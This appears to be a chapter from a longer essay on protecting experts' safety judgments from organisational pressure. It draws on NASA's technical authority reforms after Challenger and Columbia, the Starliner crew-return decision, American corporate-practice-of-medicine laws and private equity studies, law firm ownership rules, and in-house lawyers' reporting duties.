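The German trade report *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen* describes how the Department of Transportation's inspector general began another audit in November 2026 of how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers. Boeing was also planning to lay off about 5% of its staff, and the engineers' union said the company had refused to rule out deeper cuts, according to Australian Aviation's *Boeing silent on additional layoffs as watchdog launches new probe* (2026). Unit members were therefore signing for finished aircraft again when their layoff rankings were beginning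 to matter.

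## Did NASA make its engineers independent of its projects?

NASA doesn't need a licensed profession's approval to launch a crew, and no outside profession can discipline its engineers for a careless judgment. It approves its own crewed missions, so its engineers don't sign on behalf of a separate regulator, as members of Boeing's unit do. After two accidents killed 14 astronauts, NASA tried to protect safety judgments by changing who its engineers answer to and who pays for their work.

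### Challenger and Columbia

On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the company that made the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised NASA not to launch Challenger the next morning. Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints, and the engineers feared that cold would stiffen the seals. They recommended waiting until the seals were at least 53°F (12°C), their temperature on the coldest previous launch. NASA managers attacked the evidence, and Thiokol's managers asked for a break to talk privately. One of them told the vice president of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol then recommended launching. A seal failed the next day, and all seven astronauts died.

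NASA wanted the recommendation in writing. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign it, so his boss signed it in Utah and sent it by fax. The heater company could likewise have an engineer's boss sign if the engineer refused. The officials who made the final launch decision didn't know that the engineers had objected.

In January 2003, a piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank during launch and hit the left wing. Film from the ground showed a shower of debris but not the damage. According to a case study by NASA (2013), Bob Page, the engineer who led the photo analysis, asked Wayne Hale, a shuttle manager, about using secret military equipment to photograph the wing in orbit. Other engineers also asked for pictures. The requests went through different channels, and shuttle program managers shut down every one, according to slides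 by NASA. Without images, the team assessing the debris strike couldn't build a meaningful model of the damage. Columbia broke apart on its way home, killing another seven people.

The engineers couldn't get the information they needed to establish that the wing was unsafe, so the managers who turned down the requests never had to overrule such a finding. Protecting experts' conclusions does little good if somebody else controls what they can find out.

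In both cases the engineers had to prove that the shuttle was unsafe, when normally the people who want to fly should have to show that it is safe. When there is little evidence, as with the heater valve, the side with the burden of proof usually loses.

### Taking waivers away from the program

Before 2003, the managers who ran the shuttle program were responsible for its cost and schedule, and they could also grant waivers, which let the shuttle fly without meeting a technical requirement.

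The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) recommended giving this power to an independent Technical Engineering Authority. The authority would control technical requirements and all waivers to them, decide which events counted as anomalies, and independently verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or program cost. The source of funding matters because a manager who funds an analysis can also refuse to fund it.

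Stephen Turcotte, a board member, said in an article by the aviation journalist Graham Warwick, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." Under this arrangement, the heater company's head of product could still choose a shipping date, but couldn't relax the limit on sticking valves to meet it.

Warwick reports that the board had no confidence in the shuttle's safety beyond a few years if NASA relied only on the vigilance that follows an accident. People who had just lost seven colleagues would be careful for a while, but then they would start worrying about the schedule again.

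### What NASA built

NASA's *Technical Authority FAQs* describe three kinds of technical authority: engineering, safety and mission assurance, and health and medical. Each is a chain of named people who oversee projects without working for the project manager. The engineering chain leads to the agency's Chief Engineer. An outside task group checked the reforms before shuttles flew again. It concluded, in a report published by SpaceRef, that they had taken technical requirements out of the shuttle managers' direct control.

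The engineers' funding is also partly separate from the projects'. NASA's decision memo *BSA Technical Authority Deep Dive* (2018) kept the agency's existing model of independent funding. Later that year, *Technical Authority BSA Implementation Plan* (2018) ordered a plan to address a funding risk for the health and medical authority. A separate budget protects engineers from a project manager who dislikes their findings, but not from agency-wide cuts.

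NASA also set up the NASA Engineering and Safety Center. According to NASA (2004), the center draws on technical experts from across the country and does its own testing, analysis and review. This partly addresses the Columbia problem, since engineers outside a program can now investigate a hazard even if the program's managers would prefer not to.

The third reform was a procedure for disagreement, which NASA now calls formal dissent. NASA's *Dissenting Opinion FAQs* explain that management's decision on a dissent goes into the project's permanent record and to the dissenter, who can appeal level by level up to the NASA Administrator. *Dissenting Opinion Process* requires the manager who made the decision to support the dissenter's right to pursue the dissent. With a procedure like this, the officials who launched Challenger might have learned that engineers had advised against launching.

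Technical authorities still don't run missions. Under NASA's project rules, the program manager formally accepts a safety risk, but the technical authorities must agree that it is acceptable, and the people whose lives are at stake must consent. If they can't agree, the question moves up the hierarchy.

The Administrator is at the top and also has to defend NASA's budget and schedule to the White House and Congress. NASA therefore separated responsibility for safety from responsibility for schedule at the lower levels, but not at the highest one. This is hard to avoid inside a single organization, since somebody has to make the final decision. The reforms can make sure that the Administrator hears the objection and that a record of it exists if the decision goes wrong.

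### Starliner comes home empty

The arrangement faced a hard test in 2024. After the shuttles retired, NASA hired Boeing and SpaceX to carry astronauts to the International Space Station, so that it would still have one spacecraft if the other was grounded. SpacePolicyOnline's *NASA Classifies Starliner CFT as Type-A Mishap, Leadership Changes Coming* (2026) puts the original contracts at $4.2 billion for Boeing and $2.6 billion for SpaceX. SpaceX's Dragon first carried astronauts in 2020, but Boeing's Starliner didn't until June 2024, when it launched with Butch Wilmore and Suni Williams aboard.

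As Starliner approached the station, five thrusters failed, and it could no longer move forward. The crew and controllers recovered four of them and docked. NASA then had to decide whether the two astronauts should go home in the same capsule.

Engineers fired a thruster on the ground at White Sands, New Mexico, and found that a Teflon seal inside it had bulged out of place. SpaceNews quotes Steve Stich, who managed NASA's commercial crew program, as saying this was a surprise and "upped the level of discomfort". The risk was that several thrusters could fail together during the burn that brings the capsule out of orbit.

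The decision went to an agency-level review, which NASA (2024) described as the place where any formal dissents are "presented and reconciled". Its chairman was Ken Bowersox, the executive who headed space operations and was therefore responsible for the missions. The technical authorities, who were independent engineers, also took part. Payload's *NASA Finally Chooses Dragon for Starliner Crew Return* reports that everyone at the review agreed to bring Starliner back empty. Wilmore and Williams returned on a Dragon in March 2025, after nine months in space instead of the planned stay of about eight days.

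They were probably right to wait. On Starliner's way down, a different thruster failed in the crew module, the part that would have carried the astronauts. According to The Space Review's *We failed them* (2026), investigators found that losing one more thruster would have killed the crew.

The engineers' objection was also much easier to accept because they could offer another way to bring the crew home. The Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel's *Annual Report 2024* (2025), from a group that Congress created to advise NASA on safety, notes that earlier crews could return only in the vehicle that had launched them. This time a Dragon was available, the station had room for two more people, and the test flight had already met the goals that required a crew.

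### Two accounts of the same summer

The panel strongly praised NASA, writing that the technical authorities had "an appropriate voice", that senior leaders were closely engaged, and that NASA had demanded proof that the return was safe instead of making dissenters prove it wasn't. The Columbia reforms were meant to achieve almost exactly this.

A year later, NASA released an investigation that gave a very different account. The investigators interviewed 66 people, from senior managers to line engineers. According to The Space Review's summary of the report, discussions focused on crew safety throughout, but some people felt they had to show that Starliner was unsafe, when Boeing should have had to prove it safe. Strong personalities at Boeing and in NASA's commercial crew program presented data so optimistically that some colleagues took it for lobbying. This discouraged dissent. One person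 compared holding an opposing view to "pushing a rock uphill", and others remembered yelling. The meetings had no published agenda, so people attended all of them in case the big decision came up.

Roberto (2026), a management scholar who had studied Columbia, saw many of the same difficulties again. He highlights the investigators' finding that leaders at Boeing and in the program had communicated "a posture of risk acceptance" that divided the team.

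The two accounts may differ partly because the investigators looked at more of the process. The panel's members observed the flight readiness reviews, where people had prepared their arguments and knew outsiders were watching. The investigators also asked about the weeks of meetings beforehand. NASA may have run the final review well after running the summer's meetings badly. But the accounts do conflict over senior leaders. In *Message from Jared Isaacman* (2026), NASA's new administrator accused those leaders of doing too little to refocus the teams on safety.

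Isaacman's letter warrants some caution because he was criticizing his predecessors and had flown twice on SpaceX's competing capsule. These concerns apply less to the investigation itself, because the team finished its report in November 2025, a month before he took office.

Neither account suggests that NASA punished people for objecting. The panel considered open retaliation "exceedingly unlikely" and had heard no evidence of any. Several engineers still clearly found objecting exhausting. The earlier model of an objection would imply that they had little to lose, since the chance of punishment was near zero, but it leaves out the strain of being shouted at or of having to make the same argument every day for two months. An employer can discourage dissent this way without touching anyone's pay, and the kind of law that protects Boeing's unit members would have trouble covering it.

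### The decisions before launch

The reforms seem to have worked less well before Starliner's crewed launch than in the decision about its return. Thrusters had failed on both uncrewed test flights, and tests before the first of those flights, in 2019, had shown that the thrusters might get hotter than their qualification allowed. NASA accepted the risk for the crewed flight without resolving the problem. The investigators concluded that, in doing so, NASA had mischaracterized how severe the problem was.

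The advisory panel found a similar problem in 2025. It couldn't tell how the crew module's thrusters had received a waiver from the requirement on how many failures they must tolerate, apparently without the flight or qualification data to justify it. One of those thrusters then failed on the way home. Control over waivers was the main power the Columbia board had wanted to give independent engineers, so the unexplained waiver counts seriously against the system.

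Part of the reason is schedule pressure. The launch date kept slipping, so in the five years before the crewed flight, the program spent 41 months within six months of a planned launch. Isaacman writes that witnesses routinely believed the program's managers could succeed only if Starliner launched. He also says that the wish to keep two different spacecraft influenced discussions of risk. That wish was reasonable, but it could bias people even if they had no financial incentive.

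The other reason is that NASA didn't know the spacecraft well enough. It had bought Starliner under a fixed-price contract with light oversight, which Isaacman says left it without the knowledge "to confidently certify a human-rated spacecraft". NASA's engineers didn't work for Boeing, but they depended on it for much of what they knew. Even an independent engineer can't judge safety well with too little data, and can only refuse everything or trust the contractor.

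After the flight, the program initially investigated itself. NASA hadn't declared a mishap, which would have required an independent investigation, and Isaacman says concern for Starliner's reputation influenced this choice. The costs were about a hundred times the $2 million threshold for the most serious category of mishap. Charlie Precourt, a former astronaut on the advisory panel, thought an early declaration would have made it much clearer who had the authority to decide on the crew's return. Starliner illustrates why the Columbia board had wanted independent engineers to decide what counted as an anomaly.

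### When the experts' own standards drift

All these reforms assume that engineers' judgment is sound until someone interferes with it. The American sociologist Diane Vaughan, who spent years studying the Challenger launch, gave reasons to doubt that.

Thiokol and NASA engineers originally expected that hot gas would never damage the O-rings, but in 1981, after the shuttle's second flight, they found that it had. They ran tests and calculations, concluded that a seal could lose more material than this and still hold, and accepted the damage as a known risk. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage they had already accepted, and accepted it too. They documented their reasoning and mostly followed the rules. Vaughan called this the "normalization of deviance," which *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006) explains as the gradual process by which an anomaly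 becomes normal.

If Vaughan is right, the managers' reversal on the last evening came at the end of a longer failure. An independent authority in 1984 would probably have approved the same flights, because the engineers who knew the most about the seals sincerely believed they were acceptable. Those approvals also weakened the engineers' later objection, because NASA managers could reasonably ask why seals the engineers had accepted with damage for years were suddenly too dangerous to fly.

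The same thing happened with foam. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board notes in *Decision Making at NASA* (2003), a chapter of its report, that the original design requirements didn't allow the fuel tank to shed any foam. Engineers had worried about the shuttle's heat shield, parts of which were so fragile that a light press of a thumbnail left a mark. By 2003, foam debris was common, and the loss on Columbia's final flight was the seventh known from the same area of the tank.

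The safety staff did not stop this. *The Accident's Organizational Causes* (2003), another chapter by the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, found that the staff "frequently accepted critical risks" without evidence, even when they had the tools to assess the risks better. Giving them more independence would have protected their poor judgment.

Experts who share a standard can all be wrong at once, like the ten heater engineers with a bad rule. The mistake is especially hard to see when the standard drops gradually, because nobody in the group remembers deciding to lower it.

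The history of Starliner's thrusters fits the pattern well. Controllers declared ten of them failed in 2019 and three in 2022. According to Isaacman, investigations of the test flights often stopped at the immediate cause or accepted a problem as an "unexplained anomaly". It is hard to say how much of this was drift and how much was schedule pressure, because engineers will sign the same form whether they have stopped worrying about a problem or given up arguing about it.

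### Can the reforms correct drift?

The reforms partly address this problem. If a requirement says that no foam may come off, each flight that sheds foam needs a written exception, and whoever grants it has to look at the original requirement. That makes it harder to use the last flight as the standard. But it works only if the person granting waivers treats each one as exceptional, which is unlikely after dozens of waivers for the same fault.

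The Engineering and Safety Center offers better protection because it can bring in people who never approved the earlier flights. They haven't spent years getting used to the damage, and they can object without admitting a past mistake. But they come from the same discipline, and they may have to rely on the program's account of what is normal.

Physical tests are probably the best remedy. The bulging seal at White Sands worried even Stich, whose program had the most to gain from a successful Starliner. He later said that bringing the astronauts home in it was "just too much risk". Everyone could look at the damaged seal, whereas an argument about how many failures are acceptable can go on for months. This remedy is much less available in fields like AI safety, where experts often disagree about what a test result means.

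Tests and outside reviewers also cost money, and NASA has been losing staff. Military Aerospace's *NASA's 2025 safety report flags ISS aging systems, Artemis risk* (2026) reports that the advisory panel now thinks technical authority needs independence from cost and schedule pressure, consistent standards across programs, adequate resources and lasting commitment from leaders. The panel doubted that NASA could maintain effective oversight while its budget was uncertain and experienced staff were leaving. According to NASA, the panel also recommended that the agency declare mishaps promptly, which would bring in outside investigators before a program had settled on its own explanation.

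NASA has since said it won't put another crew on Starliner until engineers understand the thruster failures and have fully qualified the propulsion system. Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026) reports that astronauts won't fly on it before 2028 because of further safety redesigns. NASA plans to retire the space station around 2030, so holding to the original requirement this time will use up most of the years Starliner could have served it.

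## Does keeping outside owners out protect doctors' and lawyers' judgment?

NASA gave its engineers their own chain of command, but they and the project managers still answer to the same Administrator. American medicine and law have tried stronger rules, which stop outsiders from owning a practice or giving it orders. Under a rule like this, only gas-safety engineers could own the heater company, and they could fire the head of product.

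### The doctor who owns the practice on paper

The corporate practice of medicine doctrine is the American legal principle that only licensed people may practice medicine, so an investor-owned company can't do it by hiring doctors. Some states apply it much more strictly than others. Elliott, Watkins and colleagues (2026), in *An Update on the Implementation and Implications of Oregon's New CPOM Laws*, trace Oregon's version to a 1947 ruling that prohibited corporations from owning medical practices or employing physicians. Staff at the Oregon Legislature explain that the doctrine is based on the concern that decisions by non-physicians could put doctors in ethical difficulty and make care worse. Doctors must own a majority of any corporation that practices medicine in Oregon, but hospitals and certain rural clinics are exempt.

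Investors can get around the doctrine by using two companies. They own a management services organization (MSO), which typically supplies a medical practice with things like offices, billing and software for a fee. A licensed doctor owns the practice, which treats the patients. People often call this the "friendly physician" model (Hooper Lundy, *Oregon Imposes Major Restrictions on PC-MSO Models (SB 951)*, 2025).

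Hiring a management company is fairly harmless in itself. The trouble usually comes from a succession agreement, a further contract that lets the company transfer the practice to a different doctor. In Art Center, a California case, a trial court decided in 2024 that managers with such an agreement had practiced medicine without a license. According to Ropes & Gray's *California AG Challenges the Enforceability of Succession Agreements in CPOM Models* (2026), the managers could move control "from a doctor they disagreed with to a doctor of their choosing". Sidley's *Corporate Practice of Medicine Update California AG Examines the Friendly PC Model* (2026) adds that the court objected to the mere existence of such agreements, because of the position they put doctors in.

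On appeal, California's attorney general filed a brief that supported neither side, because both wanted to weaken the doctrine. *Attorney General Bonta Files Amicus Brief in Defense of California's Ban* (California Attorney General, 2026) summarizes his argument that a management company effectively owns a practice if it can replace the owner with a doctor of its choice, and that it controls a doctor who can't dismiss it without fear of losing the practice.

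This is the replacement problem again. The law requires the owner to be a doctor, but if investors can choose the doctor, they only need to find one who agrees with them.

### Oregon and California try to close the gap

Oregon's Senate Bill 951, which the legislature passed in 2025 and amended the same year, looks past the name on the share certificate. An MSO and its staff may not own most of a practice they manage. They also may not exercise "de facto control" over it in a way that affects clinical decisions or the quality of care. As Elliott and colleagues explain, an MSO has this kind of control if it has the final say over matters such as:

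- hiring, firing, schedules and pay for clinicians
- staffing levels and how long a clinician may spend with a patient
- clinical standards
- billing codes, prices and contracts with insurers.

The law restricts succession agreements to a few causes, such as the owner's death, the loss of a medical license, or a breach of the management contract. The last looks like a weak spot, because an MSO could draft a demanding contract and later argue that the doctor broke it.

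Oregon also voided most agreements that stop clinicians from working for a competitor, and many that stop them from criticizing a hospital or MSO while they work for it. In the earlier model of an objection, a ban on noncompete agreements reduces what a doctor loses by refusing, because a doctor who is punished can find another job more easily. The ban also helps doctors who own no share of their practice.

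The restrictions on MSOs have applied to new arrangements since January 2026, but most older arrangements have until January 2029 to comply. Practices and individuals can sue under the law without waiting for the state to act.

California's SB 351, in force since January 2026, forbids private equity groups and hedge funds to interfere with doctors' and dentists' professional judgment or to control decisions such as hiring and billing at their practices. It applies only to these two kinds of investor. Private equity firms buy companies, often with a lot of borrowed money, and usually aim to sell them within a few years. AMA's *Private equity firing wrongly crossed into practicing medicine* cites an analysis in which their investments in physician practices rose from 75 in 2012 to 484 in 2021. Health Law Advisor's *California Governor Signs SB 351, Strengthening the State's Corporate Practice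 of Medicine* points out that SB 351's requirements largely restate existing case law and guidance.

The bigger change in California may be that the state is enforcing the rules. In May 2026 the attorney general announced a settlement with Aspen Dental, a management company with private equity owners and 19 offices in the state. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Announces Settlement with Aspen Dental Over Corporate Practice* (2026), the company had offered hygienists $50 or $100 for each sale of clear aligners, which straighten teeth. If a court approves the settlement, Aspen will pay $2 million in penalties and stop replacing practice owners with dentists it chooses.

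Other states are moving in the same direction. The *2026 State Healthcare Policy Review* (2026) by the Private Equity Stakeholder Project, which campaigns against private equity's influence, counts nine new laws in six states this year. Democratic members of Congress have introduced a bill that would ban corporate ownership and control of physician practices nationwide, according to Legal 500's *Proposed Federal Legislation Would Significantly Expand Corporate Practice Of Medicine Restrictions Nationwide* (2026).

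### The emergency doctors of Eugene

Oregon's law had its first big test within months. Eugene Emergency Physicians, a local group of 41 doctors and physician assistants, had staffed emergency departments for the nonprofit hospital system PeaceHealth for 35 years. In February 2026 PeaceHealth announced that it would replace the group with an arrangement run by ApolloMD, a management company from Georgia. PeaceHealth said its emergency departments were under strain, with annual visits at one hospital rising from about 55,000 to more than 80,000. Lookout Eugene-Springfield's *PeaceHealth ER case shows that Oregon's new medical law has teeth* (2026) reports allegations that PeaceHealth began looking for a new group after the local doctors complained that a hospital executive had tried to influence patient care.

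On paper, a new practice called Lane Emergency Physicians would treat the patients. The local group sued, alleging that one Illinois doctor with ties to ApolloMD owned the new practice but that ApolloMD ran it. The court learned at the hearing that ApolloMD and the practice had no written contract with each other. The judge called the structure a "shell game" and said that ApolloMD's chief executive and the practice's owner had tried to deceive the court.

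PeaceHealth dropped the plan before any ruling and later signed a three-year agreement with the local doctors. Georgetown Law's *Stapleton et al v. PeaceHealth et al* records that the parties agreed to dismiss the case on May 20. Other courts can therefore consult the judge's remarks, but they have no trial decision on how much control is too much.

It's also hard to say how much the law contributed to the victory. The Private Equity Stakeholder Project's *Oregon and California put corporate medicine to the test* (2026) notes that all 41 clinicians had signed an agreement not to work for ApolloMD for at least 90 days. More than 6,800 people signed a petition, and the governor asked PeaceHealth to reconsider. The joint refusal probably mattered a lot, because ApolloMD couldn't recruit the clinicians who might have been more willing. Few employees could organize such a refusal, whereas these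 clinicians already had their own firm.

ApolloMD's chief executive said the company had no private equity owner and that more than 300 of its own physicians, other clinicians and employees owned it, according to OPB's *PeaceHealth emergency room deal will test new Oregon law* (2026). If that is right, there were doctors on both sides of the case. A doctor in Oregon who takes orders from a company in Georgia gains little from having other doctors among its shareholders.

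### What happened after private equity bought hospitals

Whether outside owners hurt patients is a separate question. Kannan, Bruch and Song (2023), in *Changes in Hospital Adverse Events and Patient Outcomes Associated With Private Equity*, looked for harms that patients suffered during hospital stays, such as falls and infections. They used 2009 to 2019 claims from Medicare, the federal insurance program that covers most older Americans. The claims covered about 662,000 stays at 51 hospitals that private equity firms bought and about 4.2 million stays at 259 similar hospitals that they didn't buy. The researchers compared how each group changed from the three years before a purchase to the three years after it, which removes fixed differences between hospitals and trends that affected all of them.

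Harms rose by 25.4% at the purchased hospitals relative to the others, or 4.6 extra harms per 10,000 stays. Falls rose by 27.3%. Bloodstream infections from central lines, the tubes that deliver drugs into large veins, rose by 37.7%, even though the hospitals placed 16.2% fewer lines. Infections after surgery doubled, from 10.8 to 21.6 per 10,000, but there were too few operations for the difference from the comparison group to be statistically significant.

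By contrast, slightly fewer patients died in the purchased hospitals, but the difference had disappeared by 30 days after discharge. These hospitals had begun treating slightly younger patients and transferring more people elsewhere, which may explain the early gap.

Private equity firms don't choose hospitals at random, so something else about the 51 hospitals could have caused the change. The researchers say their results do not prove causation. The data also leave out patients with private insurance. I still put some weight on the result, because harms were not already rising faster at these hospitals before the purchases.

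[A more important limit for this question is the comparison group.]

Kannan and colleagues matched hospitals by type of ownership, and doctors own few American hospitals of any type, so the study compares private equity with other outside owners, such as charities and ordinary companies. It suggests that the kind of outside owner matters, but it doesn't show whether doctors would do better. The doctrine often doesn't apply to hospitals anyway, and private equity firms now own 12% of those in the United States (Heath, 2026).

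These harms could have occurred without anyone overruling a doctor. The researchers think cuts in staff may explain them, because falls and infections depend heavily on nursing. Even a doctor with complete freedom to prescribe can have nobody to answer patients' call bells. Oregon's legislators were wise to count setting staffing levels as a form of control.

Studies of doctors' practices, where the ownership rules do apply, found less evidence of harm to patients' health. Dixit, Philips and colleagues (2026), in *Private Equity Acquisition in Primary Care and Avoidable Hospitalizations*, found no meaningful change in hospital admissions after private equity firms bought primary care practices, and modestly fewer emergency visits. The effect on spending was clearer. Singh, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Association of Private Equity Acquisition of Physician Practices With Changes in Health*,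 compared 578 purchased specialist practices with 2,874 independent ones and found that spending and patient numbers rose more at the purchased practices.

### Law firms with outside owners

Lawyers have a simpler rule. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.4, which most states follow closely, bars lawyers from sharing legal fees with nonlawyers, with a few exceptions. Kansas Courts' *Rule 5.4* also bars a lawyer from practicing in a for-profit firm if a nonlawyer owns any part of it, serves as a director or officer, or has the right to control a lawyer's judgment. The stated purpose is to protect lawyers' "professional independence of judgment". A company may still employ lawyers to advise it, and those lawyers need other protections.

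The District of Columbia has long had looser rules. Nonlawyers who work in a firm there may own part of it, on conditions that the D.C. Bar publishes. The firm's lawyers are responsible for these owners' conduct as if the owners were lawyers.

England and Wales went much further. The Legal Services Act 2007 allowed outsiders to own law firms under license, and regulators began issuing the licenses in 2011. A licensed firm must have a head of legal practice, a lawyer who has to report breaches to the regulator. The Act also forbids outside owners to do anything that causes the firm's lawyers to break their professional duties. Arizona's Supreme Court abolished Rule 5.4 in 2020, effective 2021. It also licenses firms with outside owners and requires each to have a compliance lawyer. In 2025 it licensed a law firm owned by the accounting firm KPMG. Both places now allow outside ownership but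 forbid owners to interfere with lawyers' professional duties, much as Congress forbade interference with Boeing's unit members.

Evidence on the results of outside ownership is weak. Supporters point to low numbers of complaints, and the Association of Professional Responsibility Lawyers' *Future of Lawyering Subcommittee's Report Regarding Proposed Revisions to ABA Model Rule* (2024) argues that experience has shown critics' worries to be invalid. Low complaint numbers are somewhat reassuring about theft and gross neglect, which clients tend to notice. But if a lawyer advises an injured client to accept $40,000 for a claim worth $70,000 because an investor wants cash before the end of the year, the client may well be delighted and not complain. Firms with outside owners have also done a lot of personal injury work, so their complaint rates would be hard to compare with those of ordinary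 firms even if clients noticed everything.

A good test would have independent lawyers review a random sample of files from both kinds of firm without knowing who owned them, much as the engineers in Gujarat repeated the auditors' measurements. It would also need an agreed definition of independence. *Lawyer Independence* (2010) says American courts have given little guidance on this, even though another rule in nearly every state requires lawyers to exercise independent judgment.

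Rule 5.4 has never protected lawyers from their clients. The Chicago lawyers who had the least power over their clients worked in firms that only lawyers could own. Enron's outside lawyers and auditors also worked in firms owned by members of their own professions.

### Doctors respond to prices too

Ownership rules assume that a professional owner will care less about profit than an investor would. *Do Physicians' Financial Incentives Affect Medical Treatment and Patient Health?* (Clemens and Gottlieb 2014) gives reason to doubt that the difference is large. Medicare adjusts its fees for local costs, and in 1997 it merged 210 payment areas into 89. A doctor's fees could rise or fall because of the new boundaries, with no change in the patients. Clemens and Gottlieb followed a 5% sample of Medicare patients from 1993 to 2005 to see how doctors responded.

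On average, a 2% increase in fees led to about 3% more care. This long-run estimate is imprecise, with a standard error of almost 0.9 on an elasticity of 1.5, but the effect two to four years after the change is clearer and somewhat larger. Doctors gave the same patients more intensive services rather than seeing more patients.

Relatively elective care, such as cataract surgery, made up a third of all care but about two-thirds of the increase. For these services, a 2% rise in fees implied roughly 8% more care. The amount of dialysis and cancer treatment changed much less.

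Clemens and Gottlieb explain this with a model in which doctors care about both income and patients. In simplified form, a doctor keeps adding care until

r − c + αb = e

where r is the fee for a little more care, c is what it costs the practice, b is the benefit to the patient, α is how much the doctor cares about that benefit, and e is the cost of the extra effort. Once a surgeon has repaired every broken hip, b for another hip operation is zero or worse, so a higher fee changes little. But many people would benefit a bit from cataract surgery, so b falls slowly and a small change in the fee can tip many decisions.

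If the model is right, professional norms hold best where the right answer is obvious, and money has the most influence where competent people could disagree, as they could about the heater valve and most hard safety judgments. Money may influence even urgent care. *Physician Incentives and Treatment Choices in Heart Attack Management* finds that when insurance plans pay doctors more for invasive heart attack treatment, a considerably larger share of patients get it.

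Clemens and Gottlieb didn't compare doctors who owned their practices with doctors who had other owners. But most American physicians still worked in physician-owned practices in 2012, so many of the doctors who responded to the fees must have done so without pressure from an outside owner. The extra care wasn't necessarily bad. It had no significant effect on deaths or heart attacks among heart patients, although the estimates were too imprecise to rule out an effect.

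The Aspen Dental settlement has the same gap. It bars the company from encouraging clinicians to sell more, except for clinicians who own the practice.

### What the rules cost

Rules against outside ownership take away an outsider's power to replace a professional who says no, provided that the law also covers contracts that would give outsiders the same power. They do much less to protect the professional's judgment from clients, price pressure or the wish to earn more.

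Keeping outside owners out limits how much capital a firm can raise. A law firm that can't sell shares has to grow on its partners' savings, retained profits and bank loans. Those may cover offices and salaries, but they are a poor way to fund software that could draft a simple will for a hundred thousand people who can't afford a lawyer, since the partners would bear all the risk and many of them will retire before it pays off. Oregon's legislators seem to have seen a similar problem in medicine, since they exempted telemedicine companies, as well as hospitals and some rural clinics, from part of the new law.

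Outside money doesn't always improve access. Jiao (2025), in *The Impact of Private Equity Hospital Acquisitions on Maternal Health for Medicaid*, studied 66 hospitals private equity firms bought and found that their share of births among patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes, fell by 12%. Investors can pay for a new clinic and still prefer patients with better insurance.

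The hospital exemption suggests that ownership rules would be hard to use in industry. Medicine is one of the strongest professions, yet even its rule has an exception where buildings and machines are expensive. An AI company has to spend billions of dollars on computing before a new model earns anything, and its safety researchers could not raise that among themselves. Whoever supplied the money would want some control in return.

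Expensive equipment also makes it harder for professional owners to stay impartial. Clemens and Gottlieb describe doctors who install their own MRI scanners. The machine costs a great deal to buy and very little to run, so almost the whole fee for each additional scan is profit, and the doctor becomes more inclined to think a patient with back pain needs one. If the heater engineers mortgaged their houses to buy the factory, no manager could order them to ship before Christmas, but a loan payment due in January would give them their own reason to do it.

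## How do laws protect lawyers, actuaries and data protection officers inside companies?

Ownership rules don't help experts who work for a bank, an insurer or a manufacturer. For some of these experts, legislators have instead protected a particular post. The company still chooses and pays the person who holds it, but the law gives that person duties that management can't cancel and a way to reach someone above or outside management. Examples are the in-house lawyer in the United States, the actuary at a British life insurer, and the data protection officer, who checks how a European organization handles personal information.

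### A lawyer whose client is the company

An in-house lawyer takes instructions from executives, but under Model Rule 1.13, a template for state rules, the client is the organization. If the lawyer knows that someone in the organization is breaking the law in a way likely to injure it substantially, the lawyer must act in the organization's best interest, according to University of Houston's *Client-Lawyer Relationship*. The D.C. Bar says this can mean going over an executive's head, if necessary to the board of directors.

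If the board fails to act, the American Bar Association's *Rule 1.13* lets the lawyer reveal confidential information to outsiders, but only as far as necessary to prevent substantial injury to the organization. The heater company's lawyer could disclose an illegal shipment because lawsuits over fires might ruin the company. A separate rule on confidentiality covers the danger to households.

After the Enron scandal, Congress wanted something firmer for companies that sell securities to the public. Section 307 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 told the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American securities regulator, to write minimum standards for their lawyers. The SEC's *Standards of Professional Conduct for Attorneys Appearing and Practicing Before the Commission* (2003), also known as Part 205, describe a ladder:

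1. A lawyer who sees credible evidence of a material violation reports it to the company's chief legal officer, or to that officer and the chief executive together.
2. The chief legal officer looks into it and, unless there was no violation, takes reasonable steps to make the company respond appropriately.
3. If no appropriate response comes within a reasonable time, the lawyer must go to the board's audit committee or, where there isn't one, to other outside directors or the full board. A lawyer who reasonably thinks the first step would be futile can start here.
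4. A lawyer who is still dissatisfied must explain why to the people who received the report.
5. The lawyer may also tell the SEC without the company's consent, for example to prevent a violation that would probably cause investors substantial losses.

The SEC can censure lawyers who break these rules or bar them from practicing before it.

Lawyers have some easy ways to stop reporting further up the ladder. A junior lawyer only has to tell the supervising lawyer. The company can also, with the directors' consent, have another lawyer review the evidence. The first lawyer can then stop if the second one advises that the company has a "colorable defense", roughly an argument that isn't frivolous. That is a much lower standard than having done nothing wrong.

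Part 205 also offers little to a lawyer who loses the job for reporting. The lawyer may notify the board, and that is all.

### The lawyer who objected to a shipment

Roger Balla was general counsel of Gambro, an American distributor of kidney dialysis equipment. In July 1985, Gambro's German affiliate wrote that the dialyzers (blood filters) it was about to send did not perform as the package insert stated. Some patients might stay seriously ill despite treatment. Balla told Gambro's president to reject the shipment. The president did so, but a week later decided to accept it and sell the filters to a customer "who buys only on price".

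Balla says he told the president that he would do whatever was necessary to stop the sale. The president fired him in September. The next day Balla reported the shipment to the Food and Drug Administration, which seized it.

Balla sued, and in 1991 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled against him. Justice Clark, writing for the majority, accepted that Gambro seemed to have fired Balla in retaliation and against a clear public policy of protecting lives. An ordinary employee can sue on those grounds, but the court said in-house lawyers generally can't. Illinois already required lawyers to reveal a client's plans when this was necessary to prevent death or serious injury, so the court thought the public didn't need these lawsuits for protection. It also thought that companies might confide less in lawyers who could sue them, and that lawyers should themselves bear the cost of obeying their profession's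 rules.

The argument about the public assumes that lawyers will do their duty whatever the consequences for them. The dissenting judge replied that "attorneys are no less human than non-attorneys", as Illinois Periodicals Online quotes him, and just as tempted to rationalize when they have a family to feed. Under the earlier model of an objection, the majority counted the lawyer's license and conscience but left out the loss from being punished. Balla went to the regulator only after he had lost his job, so his case is poor evidence that the duty alone would have been enough.

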